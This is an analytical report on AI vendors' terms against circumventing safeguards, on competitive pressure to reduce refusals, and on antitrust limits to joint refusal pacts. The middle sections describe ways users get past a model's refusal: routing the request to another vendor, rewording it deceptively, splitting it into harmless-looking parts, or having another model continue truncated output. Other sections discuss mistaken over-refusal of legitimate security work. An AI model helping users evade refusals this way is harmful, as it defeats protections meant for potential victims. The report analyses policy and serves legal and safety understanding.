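OpenAI has such a clause in both its *Usage policies* (2026), whose current version took effect on 20 November, and its *Terms of Use* (2026), the contract for individual users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has two, one about its own products and one about other companies' services. The current version dates from 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) also mentions other companies' services, and Google's help page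 *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* explains how Google enforces it.

The April 2025 version of Microsoft's code of conduct for business customers lists forbidden uses and content but has no general ban on bypassing filters. It is separate from the draft code for Microsoft's own MAI models. OpenRouter's *Terms of Service* (2026) require users to follow the gateway's rules as well as those of each model.

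| Company | Operative words | Service protected | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, usage policies | No use for "circumventing our safeguards" | OpenAI's | Loss of access or "other penalties" |
| OpenAI, individual terms | No bypassing "protective measures or safety mitigations we put on our Services" | OpenAI's | Suspension, termination or deletion of the account |
| Anthropic, own products | No intentional bypassing of "guardrails established within our products" | Anthropic's | A warning, limited access, suspension or termination |
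| Anthropic, other services | No actions that "circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms or services" | Other companies' | The same |
| Google | No content that facilitates "circumvention of abuse protections or safety filters" | Google's and others' | For repeated violations, limits on AI use or on the Google account |
| Microsoft | No general clause | Rules cover any application built on its AI services | Loss of access "at Microsoft's sole discretion" |
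| OpenRouter | No interfering with "security-related features of the Service", and no breach of a model's own terms | OpenRouter's and each model's | Automatic loss of access and of unused credit |

Business customers who bypass safeguards can lose legal protections as well as access. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement, neither side can normally claim indirect losses such as lost profits, but OpenAI can claim them from a customer who bypasses safeguards. The customer's total liability is still capped at a year's payments, unless there was gross negligence or wilful misconduct, which might include a deliberate bypass. OpenAI also promises to cover some copyright claims over its models' output, but under its *Service Terms* that promise lapses if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant filters or safety features.

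Anthropic's commercial terms, as ConductAtlas quotes them, let Anthropic suspend a customer's entire service if it reasonably believes that any user is breaking its policies. The penalty can extend to other vendors' models if the company uses a gateway such as OpenRouter. Under OpenRouter's *Enterprise Access Agreement* (2026), breaking any one model's terms is grounds for ending the whole agreement immediately, so a company that broke B's terms could also lose its access to C.

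### Sending the same request to another vendor

On the narrow reading, a clause protects only the vendor's own service, and the customer is free to ask anyone else. When B refuses the suspicious file, B's safeguard has worked, because B's model has given no help, and sending the file to C doesn't interfere with that safeguard. OpenAI's reference to "our safeguards" and Anthropic's to guardrails "within our products" support this reading. Companies that offer several vendors' models also treat the policies as separate. Zed, a coding tool, lists each vendor's own policy in its *Acceptable Use Policies* (2026), and OpenRouter applies each model's terms to the use of that model.

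On the broad reading, a system built to defeat refusals circumvents them even if another vendor's agent does the work, because circumventing a safeguard means going around it, not necessarily breaking it. If B refuses to write a program that steals passwords and the system automatically gets it from C, B's safeguard hasn't protected the victim. The biology platform that routed prompts away from Claude is a clear example of such a system.

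The strongest support for the broad reading is Anthropic's clause on other platforms, which isn't limited to Anthropic's own guardrails. The clause restricts what people do with Claude, so it could apply if Anthropic supplied either the orchestrator that passes on the request B refused (vendor A) or the model that carries it out (vendor C).

Taken literally, the clause might therefore forbid customers from bringing Claude anything that OpenAI's model had refused, even if the refusal was a mistake. Anthropic probably did not mean that, because the clause appears in a list of fraudulent and abusive practices, between manipulative techniques and plagiarism. It more naturally covers uses such as having Claude write a bot that evades a website's rules.

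Google's clause is even harder to apply to an ordinary switch between vendors. It forbids content that helps someone get past a filter, and an analysis of a suspicious file doesn't do that. The clause also covers other companies' services, so it would forbid a prompt that Gemini wrote to trick another vendor's classifier. However, Google's help page on enforcement mentions only the security of Google's own services.

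Anthropic's ban on the biology platform doesn't show that it reads its terms broadly, because the policy separately forbids supplying Claude in unsupported countries.

OpenAI's rules on training are further evidence for the narrow reading. OpenAI forbids customers from supplying its models' output to train a competing model, even on another party's behalf or through someone else. OpenAI can evidently write a rule that covers customers' dealings with other companies, but its clause on safeguards has no such wording. Courts also often interpret an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it.

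The narrow reading therefore seems right for the engineer who sends the file to C. It doesn't excuse the employee who wants a colleague's passwords, because asking B for a program to get them may already have broken B's policy, and C's policy applies to whatever C does. A blocked request can still be a violation, although Anthropic says that a block "does not by itself indicate a violation".

Microsoft's code has no general clause on circumvention, but it could still forbid some switches. It bars customers from using Microsoft's AI services in sexually explicit applications or to "present alongside" forbidden content. If the companion app described earlier used a model on Azure for ordinary conversation and sent explicit conversations to C, it would probably break the code, even though no model on Microsoft's service had written anything explicit. The suspicious file is less of a problem,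 because the code's malware rule covers unlawful attacks, not the analysis of them.

### Rewording the request or opening a second account

If the engineer rewords the request and sends it to B again, B's clause could apply on either reading, because the safeguard is B's own. Much depends on whether the new wording informs the safeguard or deceives it. Adding that the file came from the company's own server gives the safeguard better information, and Google's sample error message includes a suggestion to change the input and try again. If the employee instead pretends that the password program is for their own lost account, they are trying to deceive the safeguard, and OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's terms all forbid that. Even researchers need OpenRouter's written approval to test models with such tricks.

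The terms are less clear on whether a customer may resend the same words, hoping the refusal was chance, or divide the job into parts. Neither involves a lie, but a customer who does either after a correct refusal is trying to get past the safeguard. Anthropic's clause covers only intentional bypassing, so a customer whose program resends every failed request, whatever the reason for the failure, has a good defence. OpenAI's clauses don't mention intention, so the same customer is more exposed under them, at least as the clauses are worded.

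The rules on second accounts are clearer. Anthropic forbids creating several accounts to avoid detection or get around its guardrails, or using another account after a ban. Its policy also covers people who reach Claude through a cloud company or a reseller, so a banned customer may not return that way. OpenRouter is stricter. It forbids a user from creating multiple accounts to get around limits "or for any other reason", although employees on a company account may also open individual ones.

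OpenAI's terms for individual users don't mention second accounts, but opening one to escape a block would fall under their ban on circumventing restrictions. A second account for an unrelated project is harder to object to under OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms. An account with a vendor that has never blocked the customer raises none of these problems.

### Using the first vendor's output

Suppose B's agent lists the internet addresses in the suspicious file but refuses to explain how the code spreads. The customer gives B's list to C, which finishes the analysis. If B is OpenAI, the customer owns the list, which suggests the customer may show it to anyone.

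Ownership has limits, though. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement forbids customers to use their content, including output, in ways that violate OpenAI's policies, so the policies still apply after the output has left OpenAI's service. If the policies allow the analysis, the company can give the list to C. But if the employee gets harmless-looking pieces of the password program from OpenAI's model and has C join them, the employee breaks the policies even though C does the last step.

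The contract is less clear when permission depends on who is asking. The clause about output doesn't settle whether a malware analyst without Daybreak Blue approval is doing forbidden work or permitted work that OpenAI's model won't help with yet.

OpenRouter warns that what customers send may be used to train some models. If C trains on its customers' requests, a company that sends it OpenAI's output could be supplying training material to a competitor, which OpenAI forbids. OpenAI was probably thinking of deliberate copying, but the company can avoid the risk by choosing a vendor that doesn't train on requests.

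Having C continue an answer that B's classifier cut off is riskier than giving C a list that B finished without refusing, because the company is using the unfinished text as the start of a complete answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard such text, although its own fallback between Claude models can continue from it.

Anthropic's ban on interfering with restrictions could cover this, because the classifier was supposed to end the answer and the company is using the part delivered before the block. The company could reply that B's model wrote nothing more after the block and that C wrote the rest under its own safeguards. The clause supports either argument. It is also unclear whether an instruction on a developer page is part of the contract. OpenAI's terms for individuals require users to follow its documentation, so a similar instruction from OpenAI could bind them. A cautious company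 would discard the fragment and send C the original request.

### A clause against rerouting

A vendor could remove the doubt by forbidding customers to send another AI service any request that its own models have refused. None of the clauses in the table does this. Pluripo, a small gateway, has a similar rule in its *Acceptable Use Policy*, which bars customers from using the service for any category of work that one of its upstream providers prohibits. But this rule adopts the providers' policies, not their individual refusals, so a customer could still send a mistakenly refused request to another model.

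B would find a clause against rerouting hard to enforce. It seldom sees a customer take a refused task to C, and its contract can't oblige C to report it. B could suspend the customer's account, but that matters little to someone who already prefers C. To win damages, B would generally have to prove a loss, and it is hard to say what B loses when C examines a file that B turned away. Customers looking for a more permissive vendor could avoid the clause by going to C first. The clause would mainly restrict companies that read their contracts carefully, and many of those would be getting around a mistaken refusal.

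Outsiders would also find it hard to tell whether B enforced such a clause consistently. Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) reports that in 2023 only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies.

Since 20 November, OpenAI has required prior approval for any service that gives other companies or people direct access to its models. This includes gateways, but not ordinary apps that use an OpenAI model for one of their features. OpenAI could approve only gateways that agree not to send certain refused requests, such as those about biology, to other vendors. This would be more practical than checking every customer, because OpenAI would only have to check a small number of gateways. Its policy doesn't mention such a condition.

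The clause might also restrain trade, because it would limit what customers could buy from B's competitors. Under antitrust law, US courts usually judge this kind of restriction by its overall effect on competition, so the outcome would depend largely on B's size and how often it refuses. California law, which governs OpenAI's terms for individual users, voids contracts that keep people out of a lawful business, but California courts apply a similar test to most restrictions between companies.

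A vendor could fairly easily defend a clause limited to biological weapons, since the danger is serious and customers would lose little lawful work. A clause covering every refusal would be much harder to defend, because it would include refusals that protect the vendor's own business, such as Anthropic's `frontier_llm` refusals. If vendors agreed to adopt the same clause, that would also raise questions of competition law.

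Public court rulings on these clauses are likely to be rare, because OpenAI and OpenRouter send most disputes to arbitration, where decisions are usually private and don't bind later cases. OpenAI's terms for individuals do let it ask a court to order someone to stop misusing its services. But a vendor can suspend an account much faster than it can get a court order, so it will usually act on its own interpretation of the clause before a court rules.

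## How competition affects refusals

A vendor has little legal power to stop a customer from taking a refused task elsewhere, and it loses money when the customer does. OpenRouter charges for the model that finally answers a request, so if vendor B's model refuses and the request falls back to vendor C's, the customer pays for C's answer. B may also lose the rest of the conversation if the product keeps using C's model, and a customer who sees many such switches may put C's model first in its list of models.

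### What a refusal costs the vendor

Suppose B and C sell equally good models at the same price and differ only in how often they refuse. A gateway handles 200,000 conversations a month and sends half to B first and half to C first. Each conversation has ten answers at 10 cents each, for a total of $1. B refuses the opening request in 5% of conversations and C in 1%, and B refuses everything C refuses. If both refuse, the user gives up.

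B completes 95,000 of the conversations that start with it. Of the 5,000 it refuses, 4,000 go to C and stay there. C also completes 99,000 of its own, so C earns $103,000 and B earns $95,000. If the product went back to B after each refused request, C would gain only 4,000 single answers from B's refusals, worth $400.

The table shows what each vendor earns if either one changes its refusal rate.

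| | C refuses 5% | C refuses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| B refuses 5% | B $95,000, C $95,000 | B $95,000, C $103,000 |
| B refuses 1% | B $103,000, C $95,000 | B $99,000, C $99,000 |

Each vendor earns more by refusing less, whatever the other does. The first to refuse less gains $8,000, half of it from conversations the other vendor turned away. If the second vendor follows, both earn $99,000, more than when both were strict. These figures leave out any harm the extra answers do to other people.

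B could lose much more if customers reorder their lists. Suppose B refuses 5% of conversations and C refuses 1%, and customers who account for a tenth of B's conversations move C to the top. B then loses another $9,500 a month from conversations it would have accepted.

The cost also depends on how B refuses. A refusal in the model's own words usually looks like an ordinary answer, so it doesn't trigger a switch to another vendor, and the customer generally pays B for it. B can therefore earn slightly more from such a refusal than from a clearly labelled one, which gives it a small incentive not to label refusals more clearly.

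### Mistaken and correct refusals

Suppose 3,600 of the 4,000 conversations that B loses to C are harmless and 400 are harmful. If B builds a classifier that is better at telling analysts from attackers, it can win back up to $3,600 a month and help honest users without answering the harmful requests.

It would be cheaper for B to make its existing classifier less sensitive. If that halves both kinds of refusal, B answers 1,800 more harmless requests and 200 more harmful ones, earns $2,000 more, and can truthfully advertise half as many mistaken refusals. A vendor's claim of fewer refusals therefore means little unless the vendor also reports how many harmful requests its model still refuses.

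### Evidence of competitive pressure

Cybersecurity is a good example of the open competition over mistaken refusals that Weidener and colleagues noted. In April 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse defensive security work less often. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, OpenAI said its earlier models had sometimes refused legitimate questions and created friction for security professionals.

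A week before, Anthropic had limited its stronger Claude Mythos Preview to 11 organisations. The Next Web calls OpenAI's release a direct response. That may explain the timing, but OpenAI had already started its trusted access scheme in February. It offered the model only to users who had passed the scheme's highest level of checks, so it was competing for legitimate work without removing the same refusals for everyone.

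Benchmarks can add to the pressure, because a test that scores a refusal as zero, as tests in Inspect typically do by default, can make a cautious model look incapable. The ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed almost none of OpenAI's advanced security tasks, while the special cybersecurity model completed nearly all. A buyer who saw only those scores might wrongly conclude that Sol lacked the skill.

Market shares are weaker evidence. Gateway usage rankings also reflect price, speed and quality, so a lenient model's popularity would not show that users chose it for its leniency. Anthropic's share among Datadog's customers rose sharply in a year, although its models refused far more of Weidener and colleagues' biology questions than most other models did. Most of those customers probably never ask such questions, or care more about how well Claude does their other work.

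In July 2026, after American models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators, David Sacks complained that such limits were "only making ourselves less competitive", as Forlini reported. OpenAI introduced the two levels of Daybreak in August and announced a stronger security model in November. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the November model as one for finding and fixing security flaws that stays within the scope researchers set. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that OpenAI initially limited the model to a few approved customers because of the risk of misuse.

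These changes address part of the criticism, but they continue what OpenAI had been doing since February, so they don't show that the criticism had any effect. OpenAI also made GPT-6 Astra refuse more dual-use security work from high-risk users, so it didn't loosen all of its safeguards.

### Safeguards that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both said in published policies how other developers' behaviour could affect their own safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with severe harm, meaning an outcome that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing risk of such harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of risk. Both levels require safeguards, which can include training the model to refuse.

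If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that field. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

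Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism when it appeared. The last condition would still allow a large drop in refusals. If OpenAI's model refused 95% of dangerous biology requests and a rival's refused 10%, OpenAI could cut its rate to 15% and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk is the main restraint, but OpenAI itself judges whether it is met. It could easily underestimate the added risk, since a strong model's help can matter even when a weaker, more permissive one is available.

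The clause doesn't let OpenAI lower its safeguards just because it is losing sales, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have used the clause. But the framework also lets OpenAI's safety advisers consider the risk from other companies' models when they decide whether OpenAI's safeguards are sufficient, and the three conditions don't apply to that decision.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a replacement for the April 2025 version of its framework, though Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was working on one. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity under the existing framework. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

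OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, describes how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough safeguards. The framework covers much smaller disasters than the first document, starting at just over 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. OpenAI probably has less freedom to relax these rules in response to a rival, because they describe how it complies with the law.

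Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic has made some commitments to follow those recommendations if it can be confident that the relevant rivals are doing the same. OpenAI's clause, by contrast, lets it lower its safeguards when a rival is lax.

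Anthropic said it changed its safety policy because, if careful developers paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer. These statements are direct evidence that competition changed a vendor's safety policy, but the change mainly concerns catastrophic risks and pauses in development. They don't show that Anthropic has relaxed its everyday refusals.

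Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its protections against known types of chemical and biological weapons, including the classifiers that block related requests, regardless of what competitors do. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, decisions to go ahead that rest partly on marginal risk need approval from Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that chooses some of the board's members.

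### Reasons to keep refusing

Answering harmful requests can cost a vendor far more than it earns from them. If a harmful conversation brings in $1, the vendor would lose money if more than one in a million such conversations led to a $1 million legal claim. The risk of these claims deters a vendor only if victims can trace the harm to its model and a court would hold it responsible. Both are harder to establish when several vendors' models have worked on the same task.

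Some business customers also want a strict model. A bank, for example, doesn't want its staff's assistant to write password-stealing programs. Prime Intellect's advice to its customers after the model swap suggests it thought some of them depended on refusals, but the advice doesn't show how many would pay extra for strictness.

Governments can impose much larger losses. In June 2026, Forlini reported, the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a way to bypass Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. It also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 Sol until OpenAI could give assurances about its own safeguards. In the example, B gains $4,000 a month by matching C's lower refusal rate, but losing all sales for one month would cost it $99,000, about two years of that gain.

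Trusted access lets B win back refused work without answering everyone. If half of the 3,600 harmless conversations came from users whom B had verified, B would regain $1,800 a month, minus the cost of the checks. B would still refuse the 400 harmful requests, as long as none of the people who sent them passed the checks.

Vendors sometimes accept expense or delay for safety despite competition. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" from stronger security. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. These decisions concern whole models, so they are weak evidence of whether a vendor would give up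 income over individual refusals.

### Why vendors can't simply agree

If B and C agreed to honour each other's refusals, neither could profit from the other's caution. In the example, each would earn $95,000, less than the $99,000 each would earn if both refused only 1%. Unlike companies that fix prices, they would be giving up income.

Such an agreement could still break US antitrust law, because competitors would be jointly deciding not to serve certain customers. If B refused an engineer's file by mistake, the engineer could no longer get help from C. C can generally choose by itself to be as strict as B, but it takes a legal risk if the two decide together.

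Good intentions may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument and said that an industry wanting an exemption on such grounds should ask Congress.

A lawsuit filed on 18 September 2026 shows how easily AI vendors can face antitrust claims. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow development together for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), four subscribers to the companies' services argue that this was an illegal agreement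 that would reduce the value of their subscriptions. A court may decide that public statements of support don't amount to an agreement.

A pact among vendors to refuse the same requests would leave clearer evidence of harm than a pact to slow progress. Customers could point to particular requests that one vendor turned away only because another had refused them, whereas it is hard to measure what a subscriber loses from slower progress. Vendors could more easily defend a pact limited to biological weapons, because it would stop little lawful work.

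Amodei had foreseen the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that companies didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start work. The plaintiffs don't object to companies asking for regulation or an exemption, but their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, argues that private agreements between profit-making companies are dangerous. His concern applies to refusals too, since vendors could use a broad pact to protect one another from new competitors.

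Amodei's waiver might let vendors discuss which biology requests are dangerous, but it wouldn't necessarily let them promise to refuse the same ones. A law that set minimum safeguards would do more, because each vendor would have to comply even if they had no agreement with each other. Vendor C could no longer win business by going below the minimum, although the law might not cover foreign vendors or downloaded open-weight models.

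Both companies now want governments involved. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for AI companies to act jointly and for governments to change the companies' incentives. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. President Trump rejected the September calls for regulation, even though his administration had restricted models in June over their safeguards.

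A product company can decide on its own that its system will stop when an agent refuses a task on a grave subject. It doesn't have to wait for a law or an exemption, because it is only choosing which services to buy.
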